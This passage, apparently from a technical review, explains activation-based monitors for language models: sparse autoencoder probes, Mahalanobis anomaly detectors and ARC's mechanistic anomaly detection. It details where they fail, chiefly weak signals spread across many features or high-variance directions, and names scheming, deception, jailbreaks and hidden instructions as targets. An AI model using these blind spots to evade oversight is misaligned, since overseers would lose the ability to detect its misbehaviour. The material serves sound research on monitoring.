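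Making the dictionary larger reduces the linear part of the error, probably because the autoencoder learns features it lacked before. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for each code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

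Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each of the two parts, linear and nonlinear, to see whether their content differs. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The nonlinear part still affects the model's predictions, because removing either part made next-token predictions worse roughly in proportion to that part's size.

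A larger dictionary would therefore not bring a monitor's reconstruction error close to zero. Tokens that a small autoencoder reconstructs badly tend to be difficult for a large one too, so averaging over many tokens of a difficult text would leave much of the excess error.

The reconstruction error is much more useful when there are labels to train a classifier on it. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, reports preliminary experiments on prompts related to biological weapons. A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error was about as accurate as one trained on the features or on the raw activations. When the features did worse than the raw activations, adding the error classifier's output to the features closed the gap.

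Discarded weak features could explain this result, but Bricken and colleagues suggest it could also come from their autoencoder's older sparsity penalty, which shrinks even the features the autoencoder keeps. If a feature of strength 5 appears in the code as 4, the remaining 1 stays in the error. The error would then contain a faint copy of every active feature, and a classifier could learn from those copies even if no signal were missing from the code. The team did not investigate further.

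Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the loss more directly in a test reported in March 2025. They trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, using raw activations for some probes and the autoencoder's reconstructions for others. The probes trained on reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar data, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The size of the loss is less clear, because the researchers call these probes "significantly worse" in their summary but later say they were generally slightly worse.

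Average measures of quality can hide the loss of a rare signal. If a reconstruction adds 5 to the prediction loss on one token in 10,000 and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.0005. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a layer's activations with reconstructions and calculate an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss. In Llama-3-8B, the limits were tighter for later layers, where reconstructions were more accurate and their errors grew less on the way to the output. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers.

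### Features the dictionary lacks

A sparse autoencoder can also miss a strong feature if its dictionary has no direction for it. Suppose a feature is present at twice the usual threshold, but its direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.45 with any direction in the dictionary. No reading exceeds 0.9 times the threshold, so the code stays empty because a signal concentrated in one of the model's own features is spread across the dictionary's directions.

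A sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss rare features. Learning a feature reduces the total squared error by an amount that depends on how often the feature occurs and on the square of its strength. Learning a feature active on one token in 100,000 therefore reduces the error by a thousandth as much as learning an equally strong one active on one token in 100. Many of the events a monitor should detect are rare in ordinary text.

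*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on artificial activations with known features. The researchers placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. The most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

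All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The same three also failed when every feature was equally common, so low frequency was not the only cause. In that setting, one of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9%. This is a severe test because it packs 32 features into each dimension, although that ratio is common in real dictionaries.

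Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or encoder stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions came close on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with a few features. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features the model uses.

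The share of variance explained can be even more misleading. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these massive activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction almost perfectly gets a high score regardless of how well it handles the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then approximately

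total share unexplained = (1 − w) × share unexplained outside that direction.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the remaining variance (1 − w) is about 0.11% of the total. The autoencoder left 33% of this remainder unexplained, which is only 0.04% of the total, so it appeared to explain 99.96% of the total variance.

Massive activations also take up features that could encode other signals. In three of the models, an autoencoder limited to 64 active features used about 63 of them for the dominant direction at tokens with massive activations. That left roughly one feature for everything else, so the autoencoder is unlikely to encode a weak signal at those tokens.

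The choice of features to watch also becomes unreliable. An engineer might pick the features whose removal most damages the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 such features had no close match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Of 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 had no close match.

The proposed correction is to remove the dominant direction before the activation enters the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, at least 73% of the top 50 reappeared in another training run after this change. The public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders don't need the correction, because their error outside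 the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the total figure indicated.

Some signals are hard to describe with a sparse code. Sparse autoencoders typically learn some features that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are accidents of training. They removed the features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no frequently active features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of rarer features, the new autoencoder did learn frequently active ones, so these features reflect something in the model's activations.

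Sun and colleagues traced several of these features to tasks the model performs at nearly every token. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, some favour next words beginning with a particular letter, and others adjust how certain the prediction is. Many come in pairs pointing in almost opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If each has a threshold of 1, any value between −1 and 1 leaves both at zero.

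Once a frequent feature is above its threshold, the code records even small changes to it. A monitor then has to distinguish those changes from the feature's large normal variation, because an alarm that went off whenever the feature was active would go off too often to be useful.

### Probes on features and probes on raw activations

If the autoencoder's threshold removes useful evidence, a classifier trained on its features should do worse than one trained on raw activations. But the threshold also removes small, irrelevant readings, so the feature classifier could do better. With few labelled examples, it might then learn the right concept instead of an accidental pattern.

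In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or AI-written text. They trained probes mainly on Gemma-2-9B, using the last token's activation. The feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier on raw activations.

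In the direct comparison on last-token activations, feature probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers also considered an engineer who trains every available probe and uses the one that scores best on validation data. Adding feature probes to the options slightly lowered the average result when data were plentiful, and brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled training data, feature probes did no better on average than logistic regression on raw activations.

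The feature probes did best when they combined information across tokens. Using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they beat raw probes that read only the last token in 19.6% of comparisons. That figure fell to 8.7% once the raw probes could also use attention pooling.

Selecting a limited number of features filters the signal a second time. Suppose 1,000 features with independent noise each shift by 0.1 standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, a probe that weights all of them correctly detects the shift 80% of the time, while one restricted to 128 of them detects it 12% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that probes improved when they used more features, and that autoencoders with more active features per token gave better probes, while dictionary size mattered little.

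Feature probes also did worse than raw probes on most datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Smith and colleagues had expected features to do best on unfamiliar data. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, which included new datasets and new ways of disguising a request.

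| Probe for harmful intent | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Single feature | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Fitted the training data and generalised to similar prompts | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, citing this result and negative findings from other groups.

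The two studies measure more than what the autoencoder discards. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small performance gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection applies less to the probes on reconstructions, which lost accuracy even though they were not restricted to a few features.

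Bricken and colleagues got better results for autoencoder features. On biology prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoded form, their feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. They had trained the autoencoder on extra biology text. On prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues also think the raw-activation baseline was too weak. It used the highest value of each raw coordinate across the text, which works poorly because individual coordinates usually have no meaning.

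The best practical result comes from the Rakuten deployment, though the only evidence is the companies' own account. The monitor had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages. For privacy reasons, the engineers trained it only on artificial messages. According to Goodfire, probes on features lost much less accuracy on real messages than probes on raw activations did, and they also beat attention probes.

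The feature probe reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, of 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when asked to do the task in words. This comparison shows the value of reading activations, but not of using an autoencoder specifically. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many items as the feature probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted.

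Goodfire suggests several reasons why the results differed from earlier studies. Real data may have differed more from the training data, the dictionary was smaller relative to the model, and the probe classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Language may also have mattered, because features had no advantage in English-only tests. A phone number occupies a few identifiable tokens, and the model may well represent it with a few strong features. The deployment is therefore good evidence that features can help detect concentrated signals, but it hardly tests the weak, spread-out signals that a sparsity rule removes.

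### Named features and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. They accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts people have already specified, and argue that most of the negative results concern such concepts.

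Researchers have used autoencoder features to find mistakes in their own data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for academic formatting counted as evidence of harmlessness. A probe trained on the same data could have learned either pattern without anyone noticing. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems using features, but then found them again by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

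Named features can also help a person reviewing an alarm, since the active features suggest a reason for it, but the names aren't always right. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Some of the frequent features that Sun and colleagues studied have no fixed name that would be correct. In one text, a pair of these features appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair appeared to distinguish healthcare from a press conference.

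Marks sees a further use in cases where people know which concept matters but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a classifier might predict people's jobs partly from their gender. An engineer who recognises the gender features can remove them without data labelled by gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well in that example, so the task was easier than it had first seemed.

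All these uses require the relevant feature to be in the dictionary and strong enough to appear in the code. An engineer could notice an unexpected feature at 7 times the threshold without having trained a probe for it. If the same change is spread across 200 features, each at half the threshold, none of them appears in the code. The reconstruction error still contains the change but doesn't show which features changed, and finding the change there requires either labeled examples or a good description of what the error normally looks like.

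## What can an anomaly detector see in thousands of dimensions?

An anomaly detector doesn't need labelled examples of harm or a dictionary of features. Its usual score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses every direction at the layer it monitors, so it includes changes at right angles to a probe's direction and changes too weak to pass a sparse autoencoder's thresholds. But the score weights directions very unequally and adds up noise from all of them.

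### An energy test on rescaled axes

To calculate the distance, subtract the average normal activation from the new one. Then rotate the result onto the principal axes, which are perpendicular directions along which normal activations vary without being correlated. Finally, divide each squared coordinate by the normal variance along its axis and add up the results:

D² = Σ z_i² / λ_i

Here z_i is the coordinate along axis i and λ_i is the normal variance along that axis. D is the same distance as in the first section, where it was written with the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹.

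After the division, every coordinate has a variance of 1 on normal text, so D², the sum of the squared coordinates, is an energy test. A shift of a given size raises D² by the same amount on average, however it is spread across the rescaled axes.

The detector picks up noise from all 4,096 axes, which makes a shift harder to detect. At a 1% false alarm rate, it catches a shift with a total length of 6.4 standard deviations only 3% of the time. If the whole shift lay within 100 known axes and the detector read only those, it would catch the shift about 59% of the time.

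In the activation's original units, the direction of a shift matters enormously.

| Normal variance along the axis | Added to D² by a shift of 1 | Shift needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 194 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.9 |

Suppose half of the 4,096 axes have a variance of 100 and the other half 0.01. A normal activation is then typically about 450 from the average. A shift of length 2.7, spread evenly over all the axes, adds about 365 to D², and the detector detects it about 94% of the time. Almost all of the increase in D² comes from the low-variance axes. A shift of the same length that lies entirely within the high-variance axes adds only 0.07. An anomaly detector can therefore be very sensitive to a spread signal, unless the signal stays within directions in which activations on ordinary text already vary a lot.

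### Where do abnormal changes lie?

Research on image classifiers suggests that the directions in which normal images vary little are especially useful for detecting anomalies. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) found that it was these low-variance principal axes that separated anomalous images from normal ones. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the 9 axes with the most variance and 20.5% accurate using only the other 503. Yet unfamiliar and manipulated images varied more than normal ones even along axes that hardly helped classification.

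Language models can have the opposite arrangement, with low-variance directions having most of the effect on the output. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) studied the last layer of GPT-2 small, where two of 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. Removing variation along those two directions barely hurt the model's performance. Quemy also shifted activations by equal lengths along different directions and measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence. The average divergence was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive.

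This arrangement would suit an anomaly detector well. The top two directions have, on average, about 3,400 times the variance of the rest, so a shift along a typical low-variance direction adds roughly 3,400 times as much to D² as an equal shift along one of the top two. The low-variance shift is also more likely to change the output.

Other models differ. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 723 of 3,584 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the directions that matter for the output are roughly the high-variance ones. In its middle layer, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports angles of 73° to 82° between the direction that determines the next token and the main axes of variance at the final layer. Two random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so these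 angles are weaker evidence of a separation than they seem.

### Errors in the estimated variances

The detector has to estimate the normal variances from examples, and a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries. With 200 examples, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 directions, so the formula divides by zero.

Having more examples than dimensions removes the zeros but leaves large errors. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 8,192 examples, the estimated variances along the principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The detector then multiplies harmless fluctuations along some axes by nearly 12 because the estimated variances there are too low. If the noise follows a bell curve, random matrix theory predicts how these errors affect detection of a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate.

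| Normal examples used for the estimate | Detection at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 25% |
| 8,192 | about 67% |
| 40,960 | about 92% |
| Unlimited | 94% |

These figures assume that engineers set the threshold on examples they didn't use for the estimate. With 8,192 examples in the estimate, D² averages 4,096 on those examples but about 8,192 on new harmless text. A threshold set on the same examples would therefore flag nearly all new text. Min and colleagues avoid this by scoring each calibration example with a detector fitted to the others.

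A common remedy for the estimation errors is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with equal variance in every direction:

Σ̂ = (1 − a)S + a·v·I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and a sets the amount of mixing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a shrinkage of 0.05 for its Mahalanobis detectors. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) uses the Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates the amount of mixing from the numbers of examples and features.

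Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable but weakens the detector where it was most sensitive. If a = 0.05 and the average variance is 1, an axis with a variance of 0.01 has an estimated variance of about 0.06. A shift of 1 along that axis then adds 17 to D² instead of 100. If a few directions with very large variance, like the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, raise the average variance to 100, the same shift adds only 0.2.

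Another remedy is to ignore correlations and estimate one variance per coordinate, as Min and colleagues do within each layer. This works with 200 examples but can miss changes that break the usual correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the variance along the direction (0.71, −0.71) is 0.01. A shift of 1 in that direction adds 100 to the full D² but only 1 when correlations are ignored.

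### Other ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as a single cloud around one average. If they instead form two tight clusters at −10 and 10, an activation at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though it is far from both clusters. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version that measures the distance to the nearest normal example instead. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares several other detectors, including one that models normal activations as a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds.

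The cloud of activations may also not follow a bell curve. If 4,096 standardised coordinates were independent and each followed a bell curve, almost every activation would have a length between 62 and 66. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that lengths in many image classifiers vary far more than this. In one such classifier, short activations got low anomaly scores whether or not the image was familiar. Rescaling every activation to length 1 before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 models, but it discards any signal that changes only the length.

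Autoencoder-based scores rely on a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal activations. The simplest linear version keeps the principal axes with the most variance (*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020). Its reconstruction error is the sum of squares along the remaining axes, so a change confined to the high-variance axes adds nothing to the error. One detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* is first trained as an autoencoder, and then its encoder learns to map safe inputs close to a fixed point. The score is the squared distance between an input's encoding and that point.

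Detectors can also combine layers. *DUP* (Hu, Ding et al., 2025) selects the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data and takes the mean or maximum of their distances. Min and colleagues use every layer, and measure the change in activation from one layer to the next instead of the activation itself. They apply a full Mahalanobis distance only to the resulting 28 to 48 layer scores, so they need far fewer examples to fit it than they would with 4,096 coordinates.

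Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence for using all the layers. Prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training (jailbreaks) caused the largest anomalies in early layers, while instructions hidden in documents caused the largest in middle layers. The detector flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-playing jailbreaks. But it also flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so a high score did not reliably indicate a jailbreak.

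### Unfamiliar and harmful text

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests whether anomaly detection helps monitors catch kinds of harm they weren't trained on. The researchers fine-tuned language models on deliberately narrow data to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They then tested these guard models on seven kinds of failure missing from that data, including scheming, insecure code and lying about software tools. At a 1% false alarm rate, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised this to 44.8%.

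Detection of prompts that bypass safety training rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.8%. The gain also depended on the permitted false alarm rate. In a separate comparison, the Mahalanobis score added about 1 percentage point at a rate of 0.5% and about 12 points at 2%.

The Mahalanobis score worked best on the last token's activation in the guard model. Averaging over all tokens gave 39.3%, and using the original language model's last token gave 39.4%, both barely better than the guard model alone. The best detector therefore benefited indirectly from labels, because the guard model had learned from them which differences matter for safety.

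The researchers also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the detector's normal examples. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the normal examples reduced this to 7.6% without reducing detection of real failures. However, engineers have to identify each harmless novelty before they can correct for it this way.

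### Detecting a change of method in "quirky" models

An anomaly detector faces a harder test when normal and abnormal prompts look alike. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it named one like "Bob". The rule sometimes gave the right answer. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science, the sentiment of texts and whether one sentence follows from another.

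The researchers trained the detectors only on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard questions with new names, so harmless prompts also differed from the training data. In an earlier version with one name of each kind, a detector could succeed by responding to the absence of "Alice". Using 16 names of each kind made detection harder on most tasks.

Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of input to the detectors:

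- raw activations, sparse autoencoder features and the outputs of a network that reshapes activations into a simple distribution,
- attribution features, which estimate how the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average,
- probe-shift features, which estimate how such replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

They scored these mainly with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table shows AUROCs for detectors that score one prompt at a time.

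| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
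| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The scores in the best-detector columns are also higher than an engineer should expect in practice, because without examples of the abnormal behaviour they couldn't know which detector to choose. Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama did not properly learn the two ways of answering for the science, hemisphere and sentence tasks, so there was little to detect. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the training data and "false" in the test data. But Llama did learn the intended behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better than guessing on populations and barely better on sentiment.

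Changing the detector often made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the performance of Mahalanobis scores on raw activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of newly active sparse autoencoder features. Using attribution features instead of raw activations made more difference. On Mistral's sentence task, the local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on attribution features but only 0.51 on raw activations. The abnormal method was therefore detectable from how parts of the network affected the answer, even though the activations themselves did not stand out.

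The size of the signal explains much of the pattern. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. No detector in this comparison did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A calculation for the energy test predicts a similar range. If the variance were equal in all 4,096 directions, a ratio of 0.01 would mean a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate and an AUROC of about 0.63. A ratio of 0.1 would give an AUROC above 0.99. Real variances are far from equal, so the close match may be partly luck.

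EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, also tested the low-variance directions. In its blog post *MAD research update*, the full Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral, compared with 0.80 for a version that used only the top principal axes. Dropping the lower-variance axes reduced the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.75 on the hemisphere task but raised it from 0.57 to 0.67 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, so those axes sometimes added more noise than signal. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave this work a lower priority, according to its *MAD research update 2*.

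The best results came from scoring many test prompts together. EleutherAI rescaled the test activations by their normal variation and found the direction in which they still varied most. Giving this direction extra weight in the anomaly score produced an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral, but only 0.79 on Llama. When enough anomalies share a direction, the method can find that direction and turn an energy test into something close to a projection.

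A detector that judges one prompt at a time catches 3% of prompts with the 6.4-standard-deviation shift. If half of a batch of 400 test prompts had this shift, then in theory the direction with the most excess variance would have a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the shift, and projecting onto that direction would catch over 95% of the abnormal prompts. Abnormal prompts are much rarer in real traffic, a problem that *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* also emphasises. If only 1% of prompts were abnormal, the direction would not begin to be distinguishable from noise until the batch contained about 25,000 prompts. If the anomalies had many different causes, each with its own direction, the batch would have to be even larger.

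## Can a monitor tell a normal reason from an abnormal one?

An anomaly detector measures how far an activation lies from normal ones, but a model can also produce a familiar result in an unfamiliar way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed comparing the causes of a behaviour instead. Its plan, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to explain why a model behaves as it does on trusted data and then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case.

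### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's main example, a model predicts what cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake diamond. A check on the output alone can't separate these cases.

A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of pixels that stays the same over time and agrees between cameras. This normally happens because the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so it reflects light in the same way from one moment to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but this explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay in place. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake were a perfect atom-for-atom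 copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to restore the same arrangement.

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. On trusted data, f varies around its average, E[f], for certain reasons. For a new input x\*, the monitor must determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] is due to those same reasons. The result depends on whether the model handles x\* in the usual way, not on how strange x\* looks.

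Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why looking for outliers among the activations is not enough. A simple distance ignores how strongly each direction affects the model's behaviour, and it can miss anomalies that depend on a nonlinear combination, such as the product of three activations. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 equally often, and their product is always 1 on normal inputs. Any two of them are then independent, so their averages, variances and correlations are the same as if all three were independent. An input whose product is −1 has the same Mahalanobis distance as every normal input.

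Neyman proposes finding the features, including products like this one, that explain why the model does well on trusted data. The monitor then uses only those features to predict how well the model does on the new input. If the model does well but the features don't predict it, the monitor raises an alarm.

### Coincidences made of ordinary parts

ARC suggests several toy problems for testing such a monitor, two of which involve coincidences. In the first, a program turns 10,000 bits into an image containing lines, circles and squares, and a detector looks for a square near the centre. The detector usually fires because the bits specified a square, but occasionally it fires because four separate lines landed in roughly the right places to form one.

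The second problem uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later. Two unrelated gliders can produce the same readings if they happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

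Each line and each glider is ordinary, and only the combination is unusual. If each of the four lines has an independent 1% chance of landing in the right place, all four will do so in about one in 100 million images. The finished image may look exactly like one with a real square, so the monitor has to examine the earlier steps, when the program is still handling the four lines separately. A spread signal poses a similar problem, because each of its parts looks normal when checked alone.

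### The worst-case test

A messy network may have thousands of reasons for one behaviour, and nobody knows which of them are bad. ARC's test requires only an upper limit, ε, on the share of the training behaviour that comes from bad reasons. In the simplest version, reason k produces the behaviour with probability p_k, and no two reasons apply at once. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if it accounts for all but a fraction ε of the training behaviour:

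Σ p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ p_k over all reasons.

Now suppose a new case owes a share a_k of its result to reason k. Its score is the smallest share that any plausibly good set explains:

score = min over plausibly good S of Σ a_k over the reasons in S.

A low score means that the result may depend entirely on bad reasons, and the monitor treats it as abnormal.

Suppose 1,000 reasons each account for 0.1% of the training behaviour and ε is 1%. The test can drop any ten reasons, and it drops the ten that matter most to the new case.

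| Number of reasons that share the new case equally | Share still explained after dropping ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A case that depends on one rare but innocent reason scores zero, so the test flags it. A case spread evenly over 200 reasons scores 95%, close to the maximum, so it passes. These figures apply only to the simple additive version, and ARC notes that real explanations won't separate so neatly.

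In ARC's example of a false alarm, there are a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence, and ε is one in a billion. If a new case depends on only one of these types, the test can drop that type, so it can't distinguish the case from sensor tampering. ARC considers such false alarms manageable. Engineers could make ε smaller, or ask the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed more like those in training. But ε must stay above the true share of bad reasons, so a smaller ε requires cleaner training data.

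The test also needs limits on what counts as a reason. If a set of reasons could exclude arbitrary individual cases, it could always leave out the new case while still explaining the training data, and every new case would fail the test. ARC therefore wants the choice of reasons to be like picking terms from a sum.

### When only the combination is abnormal

The test is right to pass the case in the table that is spread over 200 reasons. If bad reasons make up at most 1% of the training behaviour, at most ten of the 1,000 can be bad, so at least 95% of the new case comes from good ones. Spreading a result over many reasons helps it pass only if those reasons were common in training. If 200 rare reasons together account for 0.8% of the training behaviour, the test can drop all of them at once, so a case spread evenly over them scores zero.

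The guarantee fails when every reason is good and only their combination is harmful. Suppose f is the sum of 200 independent contributions, each +1 or −1 at random. Its standard deviation on training data is about 14. If all 200 are +1 in a new case, f is 200, which is more than 14 standard deviations above average. Each contribution accounts for 0.5% of the training variance, so a test that may ignore 1% of the variance can drop two of them, and the other 198 still explain 99% of the result. An explanation that only lists the separate contributions therefore makes this extreme total look normal.

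A monitor can detect the combination only if its explanation treats the coincidence as a separate reason. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with the ARC researcher Paul Christiano, described how this could work with two sensors. Suppose a diamond is present half the time and switches on both a camera sensor and a weight sensor. Noise also switches on each sensor independently 3% of the time. When there is no diamond, noise switches on both sensors only 0.09% of the time. An explanation that excludes this coincidence still accounts for more than 99.9% of the training cases in which both sensors are on. If someone manipulates both sensors in a new case, the same explanation doesn't account for both being on. Xu would treat such a mismatch as grounds for suspicion.

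This works for two sensors because there is only one combination to consider. Two hundred parts have about 10^60 possible combinations, too many to list. An explanation could instead assume that the parts are independent, and the monitor could raise an alarm when a case strongly violates that assumption. ARC has no finished method for doing this in a large network.

Mike Winer writes in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that checking a model one neuron at a time would not reveal deception, because deception depends on how the neurons interact. He wants to break a model down into simple pieces that "can't conspire". Many of ARC's newer algorithms take a step in this direction by adding up terms that they treat as uncorrelated.

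### New but harmless events

The test may also flag good behaviour that occurs for a new reason. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training. If a thief appears later and the AI builds a wall to stop the theft, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in training. The test could flag this as readily as camera tampering. ARC describes this as a more severe problem than false alarms from rare reasons.

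ARC's possible solution is to use two sensors and look for the cause their readings share. The diamond's presence explains both readings, whether the diamond is safe because nobody came or because a wall stopped the thief. In this version of the test, the chosen reasons must explain each sensor's reading in the new case while explaining as little as possible of the agreement between the sensors.

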